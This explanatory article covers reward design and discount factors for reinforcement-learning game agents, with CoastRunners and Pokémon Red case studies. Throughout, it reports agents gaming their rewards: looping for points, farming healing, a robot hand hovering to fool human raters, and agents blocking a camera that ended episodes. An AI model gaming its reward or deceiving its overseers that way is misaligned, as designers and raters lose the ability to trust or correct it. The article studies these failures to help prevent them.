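# Reward design for game-playing AI in MMO-style worlds, and why agents learn short-term exploitative play

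## Rewards, horizons and MMO-style worlds

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that increase its total reward, a number it receives as it acts. Researchers have used the method to train programs that defeated professional players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. Massively multiplayer online games (MMOs) differ from these games because many players share a lasting world in which they fight, gather, trade and improve their characters, and nobody wins in the end. Agents trained by reinforcement learning in such worlds often kill the same weak monster over and over, circle a spot that gives rewards, or attack whoever is nearest. Players use the word "grinding" for repeating a simple, safe action for steady gains instead of progressing. Several different faults cause this behaviour, and a designer who misidentifies the fault will change the wrong thing.

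### How an agent learns from reward

The usual vocabulary comes from Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, and mostly from its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the learner and decision-maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step, the agent receives an observation, which in a game might list the nearby terrain, the character's health and the contents of its bag. It then picks an action, such as moving north or attacking. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is always a single number, and the next observation. The agent's policy gives the probability of each possible action for any observation. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

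Many tasks are divided into episodes, each a single run of the game from start to reset, such as a chess match. Other tasks go on without limit, which Sutton and Barto call "continuing tasks".

The designer writes the code that computes the reward. A robot that collects empty cans might get +1 for each can, and an agent in a maze might get −1 for every step until it gets out. The reward, which the agent receives in training, is easily confused with the score, which people use to judge or rank the agent, such as a place on a leaderboard or the points that the game displays. A designer may use the score as the reward, but doesn't have to. In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) describe a research game whose default reward is −1 when a character dies and 0 at all other times. They judge the trained agents by different numbers, including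 how much armour a character obtained and how far it travelled.

An agent that maximised only the next reward would play badly at almost anything. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of future rewards, in which later ones usually count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward t steps ahead, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0, only the immediate reward counts. The closer γ is to 1, the more weight distant rewards get.

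With a discount factor of γ, a reward of 1 per step forever has a return of 1/(1−γ). The same expression gives the effective horizon, roughly how many steps ahead an agent's rewards still count. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offers it as a rule of thumb, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps. Rewards lose weight gradually with distance. At that γ, a reward 100 steps away still counts for 37 percent of its full value, and one 500 steps away for less than 1 percent.

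When γ is near 1, small differences in it change the horizon a good deal. Values of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 give horizons of 33, 50 and 100 steps. How long those horizons last in seconds depends on the length of a step. In Kevin Murphy's overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), steps of 0.1 seconds and a γ of 0.95 give an agent a horizon of 2 seconds. At the same step length, a horizon of one hour requires a γ of about 0.99997. Choosing γ therefore sets a timescale for the game, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) points out that this timescale may be wrong.

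### Rats or training

Suppose a character can earn gold in two ways. It can kill rats for 1 gold per step forever, or train as a smith for 200 steps without pay and then earn 3 gold per step forever. If the reward is the gold earned and γ is the discount factor, killing rats has a return of 1/(1−γ). Training has a return of 3γ²⁰⁰/(1−γ), because the wage is three times as high but starts 200 steps later.

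| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Return from rats | Return from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | about 40 |
| about 0.9945 | about 180 steps | about 180 | about 180 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | about 2,456 |

Killing rats and becoming a smith are equally valuable when 3γ²⁰⁰ = 1, at a γ of about 0.9945. Below that value, killing rats is optimal. An agent that learned perfectly at γ = 0.99 would therefore kill rats indefinitely, and a better learning algorithm would not change this. To make the apprenticeship worthwhile at that γ, the designer would have to raise the smith's wage to about 7.5 gold or shorten the apprenticeship to about 109 steps.

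Ending episodes too early causes the same problem, even without discounting. If the world resets after T steps, an agent earns T gold from rats or 3 × (T − 200) gold from training, so training earns more only if the episode lasts longer than 300 steps.

An agent's horizon can also be long enough to include a large reward but too short to give enough weight to the loss that follows. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a toy problem with two branches. One gives a reward of 10 immediately. The other gives 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted return of 50γ − 50γ². That return exceeds 10 only when γ is between roughly 0.28 and 0.72, so in that range the best policy takes the 50 and discounts much of the later loss. At a γ of 0.9, the best policy takes the immediate 10.

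The obvious remedy is to raise γ towards 1, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 agents, but this has limits. At γ = 1, in a world that never ends, rats and training both have an infinite return, so the agent can't use their returns to choose between them. Below 1, a longer horizon still makes credit assignment harder, because it is harder to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine Mode Transitions* (2026) describes this problem for an engine controller, where more steps within the horizon mean more actions that could have caused the reward. A longer horizon can also slow learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), according to a formula fitted to training runs at three values of γ, the agent switches from one policy to another about 15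 training updates later for each step added to the horizon. Marcus Hutter also observes in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that for every effective horizon, some task needs a longer one.

### What makes a world MMO-style

Suarez and colleagues describe MMOs as persistent worlds with large player populations and diverse objectives. Each of these features makes the reward harder to write. Their platform, Neural MMO, puts up to 1,024 agents on a single map.

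In chess, the reward can be based on winning. An MMO has no final win, and its players pursue different goals. One wants the best armour, another runs a shop, and a third wants to see the whole map. The designer therefore has to decide what counts as playing well. If the reward combines several goals, the designer also has to decide how to weigh them against each other, such as how much gold a newly explored island is worth.

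When many players share a world, the same reward can reflect different levels of skill at different times, so reward alone can be a misleading measure of progress. Suarez and colleagues rewarded agents only for survival. The agents first learned to forage, and their average lifetimes rose. Later they learned to fight, and average lifetimes fell even though the policies had improved, because every agent now lived among better fighters.

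In a persistent world, a character that clears a forest or makes an enemy lives with the result for as long as the world lasts. For training, however, researchers usually divide the world's timeline into episodes. In the Neural MMO experiments, the training horizon was 1,024 steps on small maps and 8,192 on large ones. The total reward used in training excludes any reward that would have come after the episode ended.

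Levelling systems are designed so that the benefits of practice come later. In Neural MMO, gathering food and water raises skills that let a character collect and carry more, and fighting raises its accuracy and damage. An agent that isn't rewarded for levels must learn their value from what they make possible much later. But if the reward includes levels, the agent earns it fastest by practising whichever skill rises fastest, even if that skill isn't useful.

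Trade creates loopholes that take two characters to exploit. If characters are rewarded for gold received, a pair can keep earning reward by passing the same coin back and forth. Rewarding net wealth closes that loophole, but wealth depends on prices, which depend on what everyone else is doing, so a character may grow richer without getting better at the game.

Shared resources put an individual agent's reward in conflict with the group's. In Neural MMO, food is limited and water comes from a small number of pools. A reward for gathering food counts what an agent collects but not what this leaves unavailable to others, so each agent can maximise its own return while the population starves.

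### Four causes of short-term play

A designer who finds a trained character killing rats all day may be looking at any of four faults.

| Cause | Example in an MMO | What would change the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The reward pays for the wrong thing | A character that earns reward per kill slaughters rats at the town gate and never starts the quest | A different reward |
| The horizon or the episode is too short | A character skips a long apprenticeship because the wage after it counts for almost nothing | A higher γ, or longer episodes |
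| The agent never finds the long-term route, or cannot assign credit to it | A character never earns a smith's wage in training, because random play never completes the apprenticeship | Demonstrations, better exploration, or a start partway along the route |
| Other players take whatever is left for later | A character fells saplings because a rival will fell them if it waits | Protection for what a character leaves behind, or a reward that the group shares |

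A useful first check is to add up the undiscounted reward the long-term route would have earned. If the total is lower than the reward from killing rats, the reward design is at fault, and better learning will only make the play worse. If it is higher, the reward design favours the right behaviour and the problem is elsewhere.

This check also separates reward hacking from mere short-sightedness. Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts from researchers whose systems surprised them, and groups the failures partly by whether the reward or the environment was at fault. With a flawed reward, a solution can meet the stated objective without achieving its purpose. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot told to minimise visible clutter could hide things in the wrong cabinets.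 A flawed environment allows something the developers thought impossible. In an MMO, a reward per kill would be a flawed reward, and a bug that lets a character duplicate its gold would be a flaw in the environment. The best-known flawed reward in games is from CoastRunners, where a racing boat learned to collect points in a loop and never finished the course. The rat-killer at γ = 0.99 is merely short-sighted, because it ends up with less gold than it could have had, which neither achieves the designer's purpose nor maximises the undiscounted total.

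Raising γ to 0.999 makes training the better choice, but the agent still has to discover this. Early in learning, its actions are close to random. Suppose it chooses between rats and training by a coin toss at each step, and the apprenticeship must be completed without interruption. The chance of completing it on a given attempt is one in 2²⁰⁰, or about one in 10⁶⁰. Rats give a reward on the first try, and each reward makes the policy more likely to choose them again. More generally, Roy states that the number of possible behaviours often grows exponentially with the length of a run, so no agent can try them all.

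Even a character that completes the apprenticeship by chance may learn little from it. Many algorithms keep an estimate of the return from each situation. After every step, they move that estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the estimate for the next situation. If all estimates start at zero, the first completed apprenticeship changes only the estimate for its final step. The second changes the last two, and so on, so it takes 200 complete runs before the smith's wage affects the estimate at the start. Other algorithms avoid this delay by learning from the whole return at once, but their estimates are then also affected by every other event along the way.

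Rival players can make short-term play correct even when the reward, horizon and learning are all sound. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* interprets 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor, as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. A risk of permanent death therefore has the same effect as discounting. If an agent values future gold in full (γ = 1), but other players have a 1 percent chance per step of permanently killing its character, its expected earnings are 100 gold from rats and about 40 from training, exactly as at γ = 0.99. Changing γ cannot help because it is already 1. The designer would have to make the world safer or the training shorter.

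### Sparse or shaped rewards

The cleanest choice is a sparse reward, which the agent receives rarely, for example only when it wins. Sutton and Barto recommend this for chess, because an agent that also earned reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if that meant losing the game. In their view, the designer should use the reward to specify the goal and leave the method to the agent.

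In a long game, though, an untrained agent almost never reaches the event that triggers the reward. It receives a string of zeros, so it can't tell a promising move from a hopeless one. A sparse reward can also leave out something the designer took for granted. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a robot gets +1 for escaping a maze, with no discounting, and shows no improvement. Escaping after ten thousand steps gives the same total reward as escaping after ten, so the reward doesn't encourage faster escapes.

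The alternative is a shaped reward, which makes learning easier by adding rewards for intermediate steps. For the smith, a bonus of 0.7 per training step is enough to make the apprenticeship worth more than the rats, even at γ = 0.99. But suppose the designer sets the bonus at 4 and lessons stay open to qualified smiths. The character then stays at school for ever, because a lesson gives a reward of 4 and a day's work gives 3. The designer therefore risks an agent that never learns from the sparse reward or one that farms the shaped reward. Roy describes the same problem more generally, saying that a reward must let the agent learn efficiently and also lead to the behaviour the designer intended, and that these requirements often conflict.

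Agents cannot farm one kind of shaping, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every situation a number Φ, called its potential, such as the count of lessons completed. The bonus for a step is γ times the potential of the new situation minus the potential of the old one, so the agent gains reward for progress and loses it for backsliding. Over a whole run the terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the starting potential, which no action can change, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Wang and Soatto, in *MiniHedgemony*, cite the proof by Ng and colleagues that only shaping of this form is sure to preserve the best policy. This also means that if the best policy at γ = 0.99 is to kill rats, it remains so after any amount of potential-based shaping. The method can help an agent find a route that was already worth taking, but it can't fix a short horizon or a badly chosen reward.

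Wang and Soatto also tested ordinary reward shaping, which lacks the protection of the potential-based form. They built a two-player war game of 20 turns and trained agents in it against earlier versions of their opponents. With the game's own scoring as the reward, later generations beat earlier ones fairly steadily. When they added a penalty for losses or a cost for acting, play often turned passive. Games ran out of time, and both sides sometimes learned to preserve their score instead of fighting. This was a student project on one small game, and the shaped versions never became stable enough for a proper comparison of playing styles. It does show how a reward term that seems sensibly cautious can teach agents to do nothing. Potential-based shaping would not have ruled this out, because when several agents learn at once, even that form can change which pattern of play they end up in.

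Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, note that a steady bonus encourages an agent to prolong the episode, while a steady penalty encourages it to end the episode as soon as possible. In an MMO, a bonus for each step alive may produce characters that hide in a corner, and a penalty for each step may make dying quickly the best policy. Some designs avoid steady rewards. The optional achievement system in Neural MMO, for example, rewards each milestone only once per episode, so agents gain nothing by repeating it.

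Roy and colleagues, some of them at the game company Ubisoft, measured how hard it is to set the sizes of several reward terms by hand. Their agent had to reach a goal in an arena while keeping a marker in view 90 percent of the time, and staying off lava and not running out of energy 99 percent of the time each. They attached a penalty to each requirement and tried seven sizes for it, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times that scale. With the marker requirement alone, the agent met it at all seven sizes and also reached the goal well at several of them. When they added the lava requirement, 2 of 49 combinations worked, and with all three requirements none of 343 did. A skilled designer would search more cleverly than a fixed grid, as the researchers acknowledge, but an MMO has far more than three things to balance. They propose stating how often each behaviour should occur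 and letting the training algorithm adjust the penalties.

Most designers appear to set rewards by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports on correspondence with researchers who had published work on self-driving agents, asking how they had arrived at their rewards. Researchers from eight publications described their process, and all eight had adjusted the reward's terms or weights until the agent drove acceptably. Only one of the ten papers under study thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step length. Readers of the other nine could not fully check from the paper alone whether the agent's habits came from its reward, its horizon or the point at which its episodes ended.

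## CoastRunners: a racing boat that scores without finishing

In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on a range of computer games, including a boat race called CoastRunners, as Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people who play the game try to finish the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. However, the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress. OpenAI assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well, so it trained an agent on the score and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

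The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. It kept circling widely, timing its movement to hit the targets just as they came back. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored more than it could have by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent more than human players. The human players were presumably trying to finish, so the 20 percent doesn't show that the agent drove better or that it would outscore a person who cared only about points.

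MMOs often have the same layout: monsters reappear on a timer, while a quest is over once a character completes it.

### Loop or race

Impatience does not explain why the boat collects small rewards and never finishes the course, as a calculation shows. The numbers here are invented, because OpenAI's post gives neither a discount factor nor a rate of points per step. In this example, the loop earns 0.3 points per step forever, while the race earns 0.4 points per step for 100 steps and nothing afterward. With a discount factor of γ, the return is 0.3/(1−γ) for the loop and 0.4(1−γ¹⁰⁰)/(1−γ) for the race.

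| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Return from the loop | Return from the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 30 | about 25 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 300 | about 38 |

At a horizon of 10 steps, the end of the race is too far off to matter, and racing has the higher return because it gives more reward per step. The returns are equal when γ¹⁰⁰ = 0.25, at a γ of about 0.986 or a horizon of about 73 steps. Above that value, looping has the higher return, and its advantage grows with γ. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 made smithing worthwhile for the rat-killing character, but here it would increase the advantage of looping from about 5 points to about 262.

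*Observe and Look Further* (2018), from DeepMind and Google Brain, describes an agent trained at a γ of 0.999 instead of 0.99. The agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, though it also learned from human demonstrations. A longer horizon helps when the score matches what the designer wants, but in CoastRunners it would give the agent more reason to stay in the lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

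The undiscounted reward totals point to the same cause. With the invented numbers, the whole race is worth 40 points, and looping earns more than that in any episode longer than 134 steps. Shorter episodes would make racing the better choice, but lengthening them again would bring the problem back. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) reports a similar effect of time limits on scores. In easy Atari games such as Atlantis and Enduro, where the agent never dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a 5-minute limit.

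*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of planning further ahead in a small simulated grid. The agent was meant to push one box into a hole, for a reward of 1. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. Agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in, which doubled the reward. An agent that considered only its next reward, which included an overseer's approval for useful steps, pushed in one box as intended.

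Another disadvantage of rewarding the finish is that a boat can cross the line only once per race. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses this problem with a model of three situations: a waiting area, a gateway and a goal. Suppose, for illustration, that the goal earns 100, each step at the gateway earns −1, and the agent spends 100 steps on average in the waiting area before it can try again. Going for the goal then earns about 0.97 per step in the long run. If the designer changes the gateway reward from −1 to 5 to encourage progress, standing at the gateway forever earns 5 per step, while going for the goal earns only about 1. Under the original reward, the agent that stands still loses 1 on every step. A modest reward for a repeatable step can therefore outweigh a large reward for a goal that the agent can rarely reach.

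The obvious fix for the boat is a bonus for finishing, but the bonus must be larger when the agent's horizon is longer. With the invented numbers, 13 points on the last step are enough when γ is 0.99, but about 290 are needed when γ is 0.999. If the targets stopped reappearing, repeating the loop would earn nothing at any γ.

Another fix is to reward progress along the course and subtract the same amount for going backwards. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) classifies the boat's targets as a shaped reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. In 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem*, the writer Brian Christian describes how Danish researchers had the same problem with a simulated bicycle in the 1990s. They rewarded the agent for moving towards a destination but did not penalize it for moving away, so it rode in circles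 and earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the destination. Christian advises rewarding the agent for where it is rather than for what it does.

### More capable agents and faulty rewards

OpenAI described one agent in one game. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early attempt to study such failures systematically. It used four simulations: road traffic, the response to a COVID outbreak, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari shooting game Riverraid. The researchers wrote nine proxies, rewards that stand in for the true goal. Some proxies included the right considerations but weighted them wrongly. Others replaced one measure with another, such as average speed in place of commuting time, or measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers trained agents on each proxy and evaluated them on the true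 reward.

They made the agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Agents with larger networks generally earned more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward dropped for five of the nine proxies. They also trained a Riverraid agent for longer, and its true reward rose at first and then fell. In the traffic simulation, agents with finer control over their acceleration earned about the same proxy reward but less true reward.

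In four of the five cases, the drop was sudden. Pan and colleagues call these drops "phase transitions" because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour once its network passes a certain size. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway from a side road, and its proxy was the average speed of all vehicles. Smaller networks merged the cars, which slowed the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the cars on the side road so that the motorway traffic flowed freely. This raised the average speed, because the motorway carried far more vehicles, but left the passengers in the stopped cars stuck. A designer could not have predicted this from the results for the smaller networks.

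A faulty proxy doesn't always do harm. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so they scored higher. (Some agents also found a bug that held the plane still at the start, where it could survive without doing anything.) The count of five depends on which goal the researchers chose as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but spent more on insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they had made cost the true goal, but a designer who cared most about health would call it a success.

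Proxy and true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks, including some where the true reward collapsed. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses this observation to explain such failures and propose a remedy. A designer picks a proxy because it tracks the goal in ordinary behaviour, such as normal human driving. Training then pushes the agent into situations that ordinary behaviour almost never reaches, where the correlation breaks down. People hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, just as people racing a boat seldom circle in a lagoon. The remedy is to start from an acceptable policy, called the base policy, and penalise the agent for reaching situations that this policy rarely reaches.

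The researchers tested the penalty on three of Pan and colleagues' simulations. The table shows the true reward under each form of training, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | COVID response | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy only | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a penalty for leaving familiar situations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
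| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone gave far worse results than the unchanged base policy. With the penalty, training on the same proxies improved on the base policy, though only slightly in the COVID task. These results use the penalty strength that worked best, and a designer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate that strength. The method also makes it harder to discover a good strategy that nobody has tried.

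Later evidence on capability is mixed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the pattern in theory. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect proxy does badly, while a suitably limited agent can still benefit from one. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a small language model rarely exploited a faulty reward, while models about five times larger did so roughly half the time. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. All the agents passed nearly all the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests that combined the same features. Even the strongest models did somewhat worse on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

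The measures differ, which explains part of the conflict. A weak programmer whose features don't work together will fail hidden tests whether or not it has exploited anything. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, also warns against inferring a general effect of size from comparisons between models that also differ in training and design. The most defensible reading is that added capability makes exploitation more likely when the exploit scores higher than honest play and takes skill to find. The lagoon meets both conditions, since the agent had to time its circle to the targets' return. When the honest solution is hard to find, added capability may reduce the gap instead.

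### Who has to fix it

CoastRunners awards points for targets, and the agent collected more points than people did. One could fairly object that it played the game as scored, and that the fault lies with whoever expected a race. Krakovna and colleagues partly agree. For a researcher testing learning algorithms on Atari games, they consider an exploited loophole a good sign, because the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the stated objective. For someone who wants the boat to finish, the same behaviour is a failure, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to the task specification rather than to a flaw in the algorithm.

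The objection is right about the blame, but it doesn't change the boat's behavior. The game's makers did nothing wrong either. A score for human players can leave out the finish line, because people want to win the race anyway. OpenAI's mistake was to use that score as the reward for an agent that had no other reason to finish. Whoever sets the reward, the episode length and the rules of the training world has to fix the problem, because improving only the learning algorithm would probably make the boat find the lagoon sooner.

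Besides more careful reward design, OpenAI proposed three approaches, none of which it had yet tried on the boat. The agent could learn from demonstrations, since nearly all human players try to complete the course. People could rate its runs, and OpenAI thought that very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. But OpenAI cautioned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant when the stakes were higher.

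Agents have also exploited rewards based on human feedback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the people rating it thought it had succeeded. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human judgements. The reward gave credit for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to a key, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

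A designer can also add limits to a faulty reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a simulated cleaner whose reward came from a cheap sensor. Trained on that reward alone, the cleaner found two ways to earn it without cleaning. The proposed fix adds a constraint on a measured cost, and a strict version guarantees a minimum level of real performance. Laidlaw and colleagues object that the designer then faces the same difficulty in specifying the constraints correctly. Closing the loophole is often simpler. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Thaman removed shortcuts from the test environments of language-model agents. Exploits fell by 88 percent, and the agents completed as many tasks as before.

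Careful design can't rule out every exploit in advance. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward "unhackable" if increasing its expected return can never decrease the expected true return. They proved that this condition almost never holds when the agent can adopt any policy, including ones that randomize between actions. Except in trivial cases, such as a constant reward, the proxy would have to rank policies exactly as the true reward does.

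The designer therefore has to watch the agent's behavior as well as its reward. Pan and colleagues tested automatic detectors that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. For the boat, counting how often it finished the race would have worked, and is a much simpler check.

Such a check shows that an agent is looping, but not why. Pan and colleagues also mention that agents in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist repeated a route for a small reward even though other play would have scored more. The reward in these games already favoured better play, so rewriting it would be a mistake.

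## Pokémon Red: an agent paid for healing

Agents went wrong in Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for Nintendo's Game Boy, for two different reasons. Some fought and healed in an almost endless loop because their reward favoured it. Others made bad choices in the first minutes because the consequences were too far off to affect those choices.

Pokémon Red is a single-player game with an ending, but it has the levels, quests and large map of an MMO. The player leads a party of up to six creatures, called Pokémon, which fight wild Pokémon and the parties of rival trainers. Pokémon gain levels and lose health by fighting, and they faint when their health runs out. Most towns have a Pokémon Center, which restores the whole party's health. If the whole party faints, the player reappears at the last Center they visited, or at home if they haven't visited one.

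Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on roughly the first fifth of the game. An agent sets out from Pallet Town, beats a boss named Brock, crosses a maze of caves called Mt. Moon and reaches Cerulean City, which has a second boss, Misty, and another quest. The researchers started the agent after an early errand that involves a lot of backtracking, and normally gave it Squirtle, a water creature with an advantage over Brock's rock creatures.

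At each step the agent presses one of seven buttons, and a step lasts 24 frames, or about 0.4 seconds of play. An episode starts with a limit of 10,240 steps, and the limit grows by 2,048 for every event the agent completes, so a successful episode can pass 100,000 steps. Skilled human players needed about 16,800 steps on average for the same stretch of the game. The discount factor is 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or a little over two minutes of play.

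### Four rewards

Beating Brock takes thousands of steps, so Pleines and colleagues added up four rewards for smaller achievements. They define an "event" as an important trainer battle, a meeting with a particular character or a step in a quest.

| Reward | Size | What it takes to earn as much as one event |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 per event | One event |
| Exploration | 0.005 per map coordinate new to the episode | 400 new coordinates |
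| Healing | 2.5 times the fraction of a creature's health regained | 80 percent of one creature's health |
| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a party total of 22, then 0.125 | 4 levels, or 16 above the threshold |

The level reward is the only one with diminishing returns. It equals 0.5 × min(L, 22 + (L − 22)/4), where L is the sum of the party's levels. A party with 30 total levels gets 0.5 × (22 + 2) = 12, where a flat rate would give 15. The researchers chose 22 as a reasonable total for facing Misty. They wanted the agent to catch creatures and train them early on, but not to stay in the grass fighting wild ones for levels. Levels above 22 still earn a quarter of the normal rate, so the agent has some reason to keep levelling, which it would not have under a hard cap.

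They then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it does. Each ablation consisted of five training runs, and the results varied so much between runs that small differences between the averages mean little.

Without the exploration reward, the agent stayed around Pallet Town, visited an average of 35 coordinates per episode and reached none of the milestones. Multiplying the reward by ten was almost as bad. The agent covered 3,284 coordinates but beat Brock in only 4 percent of episodes, against 99 percent for the standard version, and its best creature averaged level 9. At the higher rate, 40 new coordinates were worth as much as an event, so the agent had much less reason to stop and fight.

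Yet the same tenfold reward worked better when every episode lasted 81,920 steps. The agent reached Cerulean City, though it avoided battles and menus to save steps for exploring. Under the growing step budget, an agent that skips events soon runs out of steps. The right size for an exploration reward therefore depends on how long the episodes are.

Removing the level reward gave the best result of all the ablations, an average of 4.6 milestones out of 7 against 4.2 for the standard agent. The strongest creature reached about level 27 either way. The party shrank from 3.5 creatures to 1.6, so the reward seems mainly to have encouraged the agent to collect creatures. Pleines and colleagues suggest that without it the agent could concentrate on events, most of which are trainer battles that already give plenty of experience. The difference of 0.4 milestones may be due to chance, given the spread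 between runs, but the agent evidently didn't need a separate reward for levels in this part of the game.

### The healing loop

The healing reward had the most uneven effect. The agent receives it when a creature regains health at a Pokémon Center, from a potion or by gaining a level, all of which help a player progress. The researchers tested it with each of the three starting creatures.

| Starting creature and reward | Beat Brock | Reached Mt. Moon | Reached Cerulean City | Heals per episode | Center visits per episode |
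|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squirtle | 99% | 97% | 85% | 13 | 19 |
| Squirtle, no healing reward | 99% | 97% | 91% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Charmander | 69% | 67% | 53% | 26 | 58 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 94% | 92% | 88% | 3 | 0.01 |
| Bulbasaur | 95% | 94% | 0% | 399 | 88 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 97% | 95% | 26% | 9 | 0.01 |

With Bulbasaur, the agent reached Mt. Moon 94 percent of the time but never got through it. Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed drains health from the opponent and gives it to Bulbasaur. Mt. Moon is full of wild bats called Zubat, which have a similar move, Leech Life. When the two fight, each keeps restoring its own health by draining the other's, so the battle hardly ever ends. The agent earned reward every time Bulbasaur regained health. Shortly before Bulbasaur would have fainted, the agent walked it to the Pokémon Center and collected another healing reward.

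Suppose one creature loses half its health in a fight. Healing it earns 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points, so two rounds of damage and healing earn 2.5 points, more than the 2 points for a quest event. The agent can repeat this cycle without limit, but it can complete each event only once.

Adding up the undiscounted rewards confirms that the reward design was at fault. The Bulbasaur agent with no healing reward completed about six more events per episode than the looping agent and visited about 2,500 more coordinates, which would have been worth about 25 points in total. The looping agent healed about 390 more times, which makes up the 25 points if the average heal restores 2.6 percent of a creature's health, even before counting the Center visits. A longer horizon would therefore have given the agent no reason to leave the cave.

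Bulbasaur had other handicaps. It doesn't learn a direct grass attack until level 15, and it can use that attack only ten times before it needs a rest. Even without the healing reward, only 26 percent of its episodes reached Cerulean City. But the loop didn't depend on Leech Seed. In at least one of the five runs with Charmander, the agent fought wild creatures near Pallet Town, then went home to have the player's mother heal its team. The same thing happened in runs where the agent had a memory and in runs where it chose its own starting creature.

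Deleting the healing reward also causes problems. Squirtle agents without it almost stopped visiting Centers. Their party still fainted nine or ten times per episode, and because they had no Center to return to, they had to walk back from Pallet Town. They reached Cerulean City about as often as before, but beat Misty in 7 percent of episodes rather than 27.

### Choosing a starter

The agents that chose their own creature made a different kind of mistake. They consistently took Charmander, a fire creature, although Squirtle does best against Brock. The three creatures stand side by side. Squirtle takes one more button press to reach than Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more. Choosing any of them immediately earns an event reward and a level reward.

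For a creature at level 5, those two rewards come to 2 + 2.5 = 4.5. At a γ of 0.997, each step of delay reduces that value by 0.3 percent, or about 0.0135. Beating Brock earns 2 points but takes more than 3,000 steps, and at that distance 2 points are worth about 0.00024. With one extra button press, the agent therefore loses over fifty times the present value of beating Brock, so an agent with this horizon is right to take the nearest creature.

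At a γ of 0.9995, the victory would keep about 22 percent of its value and easily outweigh the extra press. Pleines and colleagues tried that value, along with 0.99 and 0.999, and settled on 0.997. Instead of a larger γ, they propose hierarchical training, in which the agent also learns actions that each consist of many button presses. If choosing a starter were one such action, all three creatures would take equally long to choose. But learning such actions from scratch is difficult.

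### Whidden's earlier agent

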